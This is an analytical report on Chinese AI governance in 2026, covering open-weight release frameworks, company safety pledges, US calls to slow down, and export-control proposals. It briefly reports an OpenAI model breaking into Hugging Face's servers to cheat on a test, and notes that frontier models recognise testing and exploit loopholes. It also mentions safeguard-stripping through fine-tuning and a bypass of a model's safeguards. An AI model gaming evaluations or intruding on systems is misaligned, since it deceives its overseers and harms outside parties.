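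They also want developers to test how an open model could behave after users modify it. Testers ordinarily ask a model for help with a crime and check whether it refuses. For an open model, they should also fine-tune it on harmful examples or edit its weights directly, then measure what it can do. Some methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has worked better, because users can't easily recover something the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

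A well-equipped team can strip out a model's safeguards once and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. Hardware costs at the frontier are therefore less reassuring, at least for models small enough for many people to run.

For yellow-zone models, Tse and colleagues suggest a compromise between publishing and staying closed, and cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026 Z.ai gave the model first to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings because of its potential for misuse. Z.ai then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders a head start, but the delay protects the public only if the partners find the problems and someone fixes them before the weights are published.

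Under the framework, developers should also compare a new open model with what is already available. An open model more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive checks, including an outside audit, while one well below the frontier needs only light checks. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba takes a partly similar view, arguing that regulators should look at the danger that publication adds. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over many releases, even if each looks acceptable.

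Judging models by their distance from the frontier has another problem. If American closed models improve quickly, a Chinese open model from 2028 could be well below the frontier and still be far more dangerous than anything available today. A developer who considered only that distance would check the model lightly. Developers would have to rely on the red lines to identify the danger, since those describe harms that stay the same however capable competing models become.

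Developers must also judge how well society could cope with an attack. Tse and colleagues count stronger cyber defences and checks on DNA orders as reasons to tolerate a more capable open model, and add that open weights can improve those defences. But people anywhere can download a published model, so a careful developer would have to decide whether to base this judgement on Shanghai's defences or on those of a much poorer city with few security engineers.

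*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, is broader and less exact. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group behind it, which included contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing problems today, and says that researchers still poorly understand what could trigger a catastrophe. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. It also recommends that people remain able to take over from a system, roll it back or shut it down.

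Since nobody can roll back published weights, the recommendation, taken literally, would count against publishing any model that might cause such harms. Qiao and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They propose that responsibility for open models should depend on how much control each party has, so that the developer answers for training the model and a hospital that installs it answers for its use there. Companies that publish weights can accept this more easily than a release limit, which may help explain how the group reached agreement. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent any contributor's position, so MiniMax and Alibaba shouldn't be counted as having endorsed it.

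### What have the companies promised?

In May 2024, Z.ai and fifteen other AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

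Several companies did so. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the resulting documents are meant to define levels of capability that would trigger measures such as a pause in deployment or tighter information security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. The versions it compares mostly date from 2025.

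The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia could count as a late answer to the Seoul pledge. It came out 21 months after the deadline and explains when a developer should suspend publication. But it advises developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following that advice, although the staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Z.ai already follows some of it.

The domestic pledge of December 2024 commits companies to less. China's AI Industry Alliance coordinated it. The signatories, including DeepSeek, agreed to test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and set up teams to manage safety risks. The pledge doesn't require a company to stop if a test goes badly. A newer version, apparently from the same alliance, calls for signatories to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency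 Preparedness in China* interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested for frontier risks but hasn't published the results, and these tests are not a promise. They may be thorough, and a company that tests in secret could be more careful than one that signs a pledge and does nothing, but outsiders can't tell. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is a clearer commitment because the company has told the public which dangers it will check for.

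| Commitment | What the company agreed to do | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, Seoul, 2024 | Set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | Being unable to keep risks below its own thresholds |
| Industry alliance, 2024 | Set up a safety team, test models, protect data, be more transparent | No stopping point |
| DeepSeek's unpublished tests | Nothing | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Test its strongest models for four dangers before publishing the weights | Its own reviewers withholding approval |

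Signatories to either pledge face no fine for breaking it, and DeepSeek can change its policy at any time. The Seoul pledge is the only one of the four with an explicit limit on development, though each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them very high. The alliance's pledge may have more influence in practice because its signatories must keep working with Chinese regulators, but it contains few specific requirements that a regulator could check.

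### The proposal to slow down

American calls for a slowdown grew through the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic asked the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, warning that within two years AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry. The petition came just after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test.

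In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the plan. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) notes that Donald Trump rejected new limits the same day, so the plan Beijing rejected was not an offer from the American government.

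Chinese critics have focused on Amodei's motives. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June warning. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. A company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to make its technology sound powerful, but this is weak evidence about the risk itself, because Amodei could be right even if he is self-interested.

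The objection to his terms is stronger. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and both agree to work at half speed. The Chinese company would need a year to reach its rival's current level, and longer if it also lost access to foreign chips and data centres. A Chinese scientist who was very worried about loss of control could reasonably refuse this deal and still want a different one. Yao's support for a ban on superintelligence, which involves no chip controls, is consistent with that view, as are the private conversations Zhuang reported.

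An agreement on better terms would still be hard to reach. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, returned to the subject on 30 November, this time with evidence that their companies had slowed down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said that OpenAI's slowdown had come "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also proposed American laws that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities and let a safety agency block dangerous jumps in ability.

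### What did Gao Wen and Gong Ke propose?

Two days later, senior Chinese scientists responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Most public information about the exchange comes from one *South China Morning Post* article, which other outlets have summarised. Xinhua's report on the forum omits the dispute and quotes Harry Shum, council chair of the host university, as saying that the question for AI has moved from what it can do to what it should do.

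Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told the forum. He opposed restrictions "that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He would still restrict AI that might exceed its "original design limits" or change its own goals without human involvement, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier*.

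The argument for this is sensible. People worry about AI for many different reasons, including jobs, fraud, cheating in schools and human extinction. If each worry justified holding back the whole technology, progress could stop before anyone had shown that a particular system was dangerous. Delaying better AI also deprives people of its benefits. Gong Ke, who spoke on the same panel, made a related point in a July interview with Lin and Chen (2026), in *From digital to embodied intelligence*. He said that AI must serve sustainable development and that this was not negotiable.

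But a pause in training frontier models wouldn't take existing models away from anyone. A clinic in Guizhou could keep using its open model, and could probably get much more out of it with better software and staff training. A pause would forgo the extra benefit of models that nobody has built yet. That benefit might be very large, for instance if one of them helped to cure a common cancer, but it's much harder to estimate than Gao's slogan implies.

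Gao's exception also does little about misuse, because it deals with loss of control. A model that finds flaws in a power grid's software may be doing exactly what its developers designed it to do, with its goals unchanged, yet a criminal could use it to cause a blackout. Misuse is the danger that most concerns the security officials, and it is the main reason Tse and colleagues want extra tests before publication.

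"Original design limits" is also hard to apply to a language model. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do, so most large models have some abilities that nobody specifically planned. Gao's exception covers nearly all frontier models if every unplanned ability counts, but it may cover no released model if only escape from human control counts.

Recursive self-improvement, which took up much of the discussion, is an awkward case for the same reason. Panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. A system built specifically to design its successor would be working within its design while doing what worries Amodei. The red line that Yao agreed to in 2024 is clearer here, since it permits self-improvement only with explicit human approval and help.

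Gong runs a Chinese institute that studies strategies for AI development. He told the forum that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should determine how fast AI advances. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies follow strict safety rules and still innovate. He sees AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted to make incident reports compulsory.

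The comparison with aviation supports tighter control than Gong seemed to suggest. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers, regardless of demand, and they can ground it later. After two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, China's aviation authority grounded the model in March 2019, before any other major regulator. If China treated AI the same way, a company would need official approval before launching a frontier model, and officials would need a way to withdraw it afterwards. They could order a company to shut down a hosted model, but they couldn't withdraw an open model once people had downloaded it.

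Compulsory incident reports would give regulators and other developers information that they mostly lack now, without stopping anyone from training or publishing a model. The World Internet Conference report, in which Gong's institute took part, assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Reports work best for problems that happen often enough to learn from, such as fraud or faulty AI agents. They are less useful for disasters so large that even the first must be prevented. For those, Qiao and colleagues recommend tests before deployment.

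With open weights, it's also unclear who would file the report. Z.ai may never hear about a failure inside a bank that downloaded GLM-5.3. The duty to report would have to fall at least partly on the bank, which may not want to publicise its mistake.

China and the United States may have a channel for sharing such reports. After Xi and Trump met in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. As of December, the status of both arrangements was unclear, and senior officials did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

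### Does Xue Lan's warning undermine Gao's argument?

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, moderated the panel. He warned that companies building the leading models might not know in advance when one of them would cross the limits set for it. Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that Xue called for a slowdown. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026) presents the forum as a Chinese rejection of the American proposals, which is accurate for Gao and Gong. But Xue's warning raises a problem for Gao's argument, because restricting only certain systems requires someone to recognise them in time.

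The warning leaves most of Gao's position intact if a company can measure a model's abilities after training, even if it can't predict them beforehand. The company can then train the model, test it and lock it away if it fails. But the model could still cause harm inside the company or during a test, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows.

The warning is more serious if the tests miss problems. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba worries that better training methods could bring out hidden abilities years after release. By then a company could still withdraw a hosted model, but not one whose weights it had published. Gao has praised DeepSeek for releasing models that other developers can adapt, but discovering a hidden ability late would matter most for such models.

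Xue's point is also a problem for the Shanghai framework. For example, on a test with a yellow line at 60 and a red line at 80, a company whose models improve by about ten points each time, from 55 to 65 to 75, gets two warnings before a model reaches 85. But if a new training method adds thirty points at once, the score goes from 55 to 85 with no warning. Recursive self-improvement could make such jumps more common.

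The company could lower the yellow line, test the model at several points during training and stop if the score rises too fast, or take smaller steps between models. The last two measures are mild limits on development, and they would apply to models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. Xue's warning therefore justifies more caution than Gao's rule allows. But it doesn't justify slowing every developer equally, because a company whose models are far below the yellow line could see an unexpected jump in capability without crossing it.

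In Hong Kong, Gao and Gong both rejected a slowdown, but their approaches differ when a developer's tests of a new model are inconclusive. Gao would let development continue unless a system showed particular signs of danger. Gong's comparison with aviation implies that the model should be held back, because aviation regulators require a manufacturer to provide enough evidence that an aircraft is safe before passengers board. Gao could object that no test can rule out every unknown ability, so a rule against models that might be dangerous would stop all of them. That's true if the rule demands certainty, but aviation regulators don't demand it.

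## How did officials come to consider limits on foreign access?

In the spring of 2026, Chinese officials were mainly trying to stop AI companies and their staff from taking technology abroad. By July they were asking the big developers about restricting foreigners' access to the models themselves. The government announced some of the steps in between, but the rest are known only from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

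| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | The state planner orders Meta's purchase of Manus undone | Official notice |
| 26 May | Bloomberg reports that some leading AI staff need approval to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
| 1 June | The State Council publishes rules on overseas investment | Official text |
| About 7 June to 7 July | MOFCOM leads meetings with AI companies about foreign access | Anonymous sources |
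| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Anthropic and a US official |
| 17 July | Xi encourages open source in Shanghai | Official text |
| 21 July | The *Financial Times* reports talks on weights, training data and chip designs | Anonymous sources |

### The Manus order

Manus, a Chinese startup that makes an AI agent, moved to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would review whether the deal broke rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls. Meta replied in March that it had complied with the law. Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says officials called Manus's chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country.

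On 27 April the NDRC, the state planner, announced that it had prohibited the foreign acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. The notice, reproduced in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reason beyond "laws and regulations". OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't name Meta, the buyer.

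The NDRC blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus through a foreign investment security review, a process the government had never publicly used before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The rules for these reviews date from 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that the decision is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

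The order restricted who could own Manus. It didn't stop foreigners from using the company's product, and it didn't affect anyone's right to publish a model. But it showed that Beijing could still exercise authority over a company that had moved to Singapore.

### Travel approval and the June rules

A month later, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad (carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't necessarily need permission. The authorities were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their rank, so a junior researcher with rare skills might need approval when a senior manager did not.

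Bloomberg's sources said the travel policy wasn't necessarily linked to Manus. MIIT, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. Earlier accounts of DeepSeek employees surrendering their passports make the report plausible, but nobody outside the government knows how many people the policy covers.

The June rules, published as the State Council's Regulation on Outbound Investment, took effect on 1 July. They let officials review overseas investments, and sales of related assets, that may affect national security. Article 13, as translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, also forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology by sending staff abroad, training people there or giving technical guidance from China. Investors need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways.

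A Shenzhen company that sends engineers to teach a restricted training method to local staff at its new Singapore laboratory could break the outbound investment regulation, even if the engineers carry no files. According to *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the regulation also covers technology licences in which nobody buys a share of a company, and offshore restructurings of the kind Manus had used, which some lawyers call a "Singapore Wash".

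Article 13, however, applies only to technologies that other Chinese laws already prohibit or restrict, and it doesn't add any AI models to their lists. The regulation also applies to overseas investment, and it isn't clear that posting weights on a public website counts as investment. To control downloads, officials would need either a different rule or a longer list of restricted technologies.

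Officials said they had spent more than a year drafting the regulation, so they must have started before Meta bought Manus. The Manus case therefore can't have been the regulation's origin, although some observers connect the two. Yeni Şafak's *Beijing tightens outbound investment rules with security focus* (2026) reports that the State Council approved the text on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order. MOFCOM had been reviewing the deal since January, so the case could still have influenced the final version.

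### What did officials discuss with the companies?

On 7 July Reuters reported that authorities had met leading technology companies "over the past month" about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. MOFCOM led the meetings, and NDRC officials attended. The story, carried by The Straits Times, names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies present. It doesn't name DeepSeek or Moonshot, although the list may be incomplete.

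On 21 July, the *Financial Times* then reported on MOFCOM's consultations with the same three companies. The table shows how many people each newsroom cited for each idea.

| Possible restriction | Reported by | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Reuters | Three |
| Applying those limits to open models as well as closed ones | Reuters | Two |
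| Making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | Reuters | One |
| Restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups | Reuters | The same one |
| Restricting foreigners' downloads of model weights | *Financial Times* | Two |
| Restricting transfers of training data abroad | *Financial Times* | Two |
| Stopping foreign companies from making advanced chips to Chinese designs | *Financial Times* | Two |
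| Tighter control of foreign takeovers, especially of companies that make AI agents | *Financial Times* | Two |

The two reports partly support each other, but the five sources may not be five different people, and they may have attended different meetings. The points about leaks and funding, which rest on one person, are the least certain.

The reported talks covered much more than open models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials also asked whether to bar companies such as Qualcomm and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance.

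Reuters wrote of "overseas access", which could include use over the internet. The *Financial Times* reported more specifically that foreign customers would keep access to the models and services but might no longer be able to download the weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft made a similar distinction by exempting API access while covering deployment overseas. This makes the July reports more credible, though it doesn't confirm everything in them.

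No official confirmed either account at the time. MOFCOM, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to Reuters. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were still discussing the scope and that the limits might apply only to future models. The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* reports that the ministry's talks included a tiered review that would keep some models in China. But Reuters attributed that idea to the legal scholars' roundtable in May and said it could not learn how any new restrictions might work.

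### Did the American order prompt the talks?

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its leading model for the general public, and Mythos 5, its model for cybersecurity professionals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

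The US government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 then returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations.

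The American order came too late to have caused the Manus decision, the travel policy or the June rules, but it could have prompted some of the meetings. Reuters placed the meetings in the "past month", or roughly 7 June to 7 July, and the order reached Anthropic early on 13 June, Beijing time. No public source gives the date of MOFCOM's first meeting, so it is unclear whether the talks began before or after the order.

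A Shenzhen commerce centre listed the order among foreign trade measures in its weekly bulletin on 22 June, so Chinese trade officials could have known about it. But the bulletin is evidence only that officials in one city were following the news.

Mythos is more likely than the American order to have influenced the talks. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Anthropic had announced the first version in April, well before the meetings. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. If officials agreed, they would soon have had to decide who could use the Chinese model.

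The order may still have influenced what officials asked for. Anthropic could withdraw its models in an evening because it hosted them. To restrict an open model, Chinese officials would have to act before it was published. That may be why they were discussing unreleased models, although Reuters' sources didn't give this reason.

### How could Beijing promote open source at the same time?

In his Shanghai speech, given between the two press reports, Xi encouraged open source only in general terms, so officials could discuss exceptions without contradicting him.

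China could combine the two policies by applying them to different models. For example, it could encourage a clinic in Kenya to download a small Qwen model but hold back the weights of Alibaba's next flagship. It could also let foreigners use the flagship online without releasing its weights, an approach the *Financial Times* described. A Kenyan company that only wants cheap answers would hardly notice the difference, but a Kenyan bank that wants to keep its customers' records on its own computers would need the weights.

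The second approach would also require a lot of computing power in China. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers while it was the only host of Kimi K3. If officials had permanently kept the weights in China, there might not have been enough capacity to serve many of the foreign customers who were allowed to use the model.

In *China wants the world to use its AI*, Tan (2026) describes China's competing goals of making its technology indispensable abroad and keeping the most valuable parts under control. China released a plan at the Shanghai conference to promote its open-source models overseas. Tan thinks foreign adoption could also create markets for Chinese chips and cloud services. China's semiconductor exports were 122% higher by value in June than a year earlier, so the commercial interest is large, although that figure covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips.

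MOFCOM was itself pursuing both objectives. On 27 July, six days after the *Financial Times* report, it defended Chinese developers against American threats of sanctions. American officials had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* translates the ministry's denial. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's defence cited American companies' wish to keep using Chinese open-source models. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day.

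The ministry could object to the US government cutting off access to Chinese models and want the power to do so itself without contradicting itself, since a trade ministry might see both positions as defending Chinese companies' interests. But for an American startup that depends on the models, either government's restriction would have much the same effect.

### Why might officials want these limits?

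Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argues that Beijing wants the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington has been developing. The CAC could hold up a chatbot meant for the Chinese public, but no standard Chinese procedure let regulators block the release of a model itself or decide who could use it. Trivium is mainly concerned that an open model as capable as Mythos could help foreigners, including Americans without access to the best American models, attack China. Attacks on other countries with such a model could also damage China's reputation.

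This explanation fits the worries about Mythos and the interest in unreleased models. It doesn't explain the chip proposal, since stopping TSMC from making a Huawei chip wouldn't help prevent a cyberattack. The training data and takeover proposals fit better with a wish to protect Chinese know-how, which had also been a concern in the Manus case. Officials may have had both aims, and ministries may have differed over which mattered more.

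Fortune (2026) treats the talks as the latest in a long series of tit-for-tat trade restrictions. The rivalry clearly matters, but the dates don't support the idea that China simply copied the June order. Li (2026), a Beijing lawyer writing about the investment rules, points out that the United States, the European Union and Japan have also tightened controls on capital. Li sees this as a common response to a more divided world economy rather than imitation.

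Some observers cited by The Next Web thought China might want leverage in trade negotiations, since it had been pressing Washington to relax chip controls. Threatening to withhold Chinese models would have some force because many American companies had come to rely on them. But it would be a weaker threat than withholding rare earths, metals that China has used as leverage before, because American companies could keep the models they had already downloaded or switch to more expensive American ones. If officials did want leverage, leaks about the talks might have given them nearly as much as a new rule would, which is another reason to be cautious about anonymous accounts.

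### What did the companies say?

Some people in the industry reportedly told officials that stricter limits might hold back innovation and leave Chinese models with fewer users abroad. TechRepublic attributes this to the *Financial Times* report, but doesn't say which companies gave the warning. No other industry argument from the talks has become public.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai wouldn't necessarily have made the same case. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed, so a limit on downloads would have hurt it relatively little and might have helped it by restricting its rivals. Z.ai had more to lose because open releases brought it much of its foreign attention. A limit on API access would have hurt all three if they wanted foreign customers.

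Alibaba and Z.ai kept publishing weights in August, after the reported talks, so officials evidently hadn't stopped all new open releases by then. The releases don't show what either company told MOFCOM, because a developer that expected a ban might well have hurried to publish beforehand.

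## What would the October 2026 export proposal restrict?

The October proposal would mainly restrict private transfers of China's most advanced AI technology to foreign companies. People abroad could still use Chinese models online. Developers could still publish the weights of most models, although the most advanced would need a licence that the government promises to issue almost automatically. A few technologies, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data, couldn't leave China at all.

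### A draft list and a duty already in force

Announcement No. 48 contains two measures, only one of which is a draft. In the draft, MOFCOM and the science ministry propose adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Of these additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and calls this revision routine.

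The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. The notice gives no date for the final catalogue, and it's unclear whether one has been published. The official explanations and press analyses date from October, so they describe the draft, and any of its numbers could change in the final version.

The other measure took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on a MOFCOM website. This includes companies that had begun an export before that date but not finished it. Three kinds of transaction count:

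- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- letting a foreign party become the owner or controller of technology held in China

MOFCOM can add others by notice. The form covers the technology's exporter, recipient, destination and purpose, and the amount of money involved.

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's published answers to reporters. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. The notice doesn't say that officials must approve a registration before the export goes ahead, or that they may refuse one, so on paper the requirement is a duty to inform the government. But a company would probably hesitate to continue if an official called to object.

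The rule on foreign ownership recalls the sale of Manus to Meta. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, says that the case was an important impetus for the new controls. It adds that Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again. The June rules on overseas investment rely on other laws to define which technologies they cover, and the revised catalogue would add large models, agents and other AI technologies.

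### What companies could not export, or would need permission to export

Once the catalogue is final, companies may not export a prohibited technology at all. They may apply for a licence to export a restricted one. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in discussions of the draft, explains the difference in Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). Across all three fields, the draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The main AI items are these:

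| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; models that meet any one of three tests of scale or ability |
| Agents | High-performance agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set levels of performance |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
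| Chips | None | Advanced designs for processors, flash storage and memory |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

Chinese law protects core data most strictly because it bears directly on national security. Important data is the next level down. Both rules apply regardless of the model's size. Suppose a startup in Chengdu trained a model on hospital records from all over China. If regulators classified the records as important data, the startup would need a licence to install the model in a Thai hospital, even if the model were small enough to run on a laptop.

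The rules for agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks, are more detailed. As Nanfengchuang sets them out, an agent technology becomes restricted if it can do any one of three things:

- break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success in the steps
- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent needs
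- work with at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more

According to the magazine, these rules could affect the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transferred or installed the technology abroad.

These figures mean little without an agreed set of tasks. An agent might complete 95% of the steps in booking a holiday but 40% of those in repairing a database. Neither the ministry's answers nor the magazine's summary names a standard test, so a company could reach different conclusions about the same agent depending on the tasks it chose.

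A separate rule covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. It applies only to agents that meet all of its requirements, which include controlling at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beating 90% of people at a standard game. Such technology has obvious military value, but the rule may also cover systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games. The companies could still sell the games abroad but might need a licence to export the decision-making engine behind them.

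The draft treats chips similarly. Huawei could sell finished chips to a customer in Dubai without a licence, because the ministry excludes products made with the listed technologies, but it would need a licence to sell that customer an advanced chip design. The restricted designs include those for manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below. Nanfengchuang says this is a low bar, meant to stop foreign companies from acquiring the designs through joint ventures. A Chinese company would also need a licence to sell a complete 10,000-chip computing centre to a Gulf state. If it built the centre abroad and ran it itself, it would qualify for an automatic licence.

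### Three tests for a large model

A model that avoids both kinds of sensitive data still becomes restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Nanfengchuang applies the tests to four Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but the magazine puts it in the global top ten, so it would be restricted if its weights were not already public. The licensing rules would fully apply only to ERNIE 5.0, because it is the only one of the four that people can't download.

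The size test and the compute test can give very different results because of the way developers now build large models. Many use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small share of the parameters helps to process each token. Engineers call these the active parameters, and they largely determine the cost of training:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is approximate. Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

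A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would meet the size test before training begins. To meet the compute test, the developer would have to train it on 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 50 billion) tokens, or about 333 trillion. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 9% of the compute threshold. The size test can therefore cover a model that uses few of its parameters at a time, even when its training compute is far below the threshold.

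By contrast, a model that uses all its parameters on every token can meet the compute test without meeting the size test. One with 500 billion parameters, a quarter of the size threshold, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens. The two tests therefore cover different designs, and a developer that wanted to stay outside both would have to limit the model's size as well as its training compute.

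The formula also leaves out some computation. After the main training run, developers often have a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct answers, which can take a lot of computing power. Neither the ministry's answers nor Nanfengchuang's summary explains whether this computation, or that used in failed training runs, counts towards the 10²⁶. For a model close to the threshold, including it could determine whether the developer needs a licence.

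Parameter counts are easier to check, but they measure danger poorly. The proposal would restrict a badly trained model with 2.1 trillion parameters, and without the ranking test it might not restrict an excellent one with 1.9 trillion.

### How can a new model have a ranking?

Public leaderboards do not rank a model that only its developer has used. The ministry's spokesperson did not name a leaderboard either. For now, companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register, so a developer would presumably run common benchmarks privately and compare the results with rivals' published scores.

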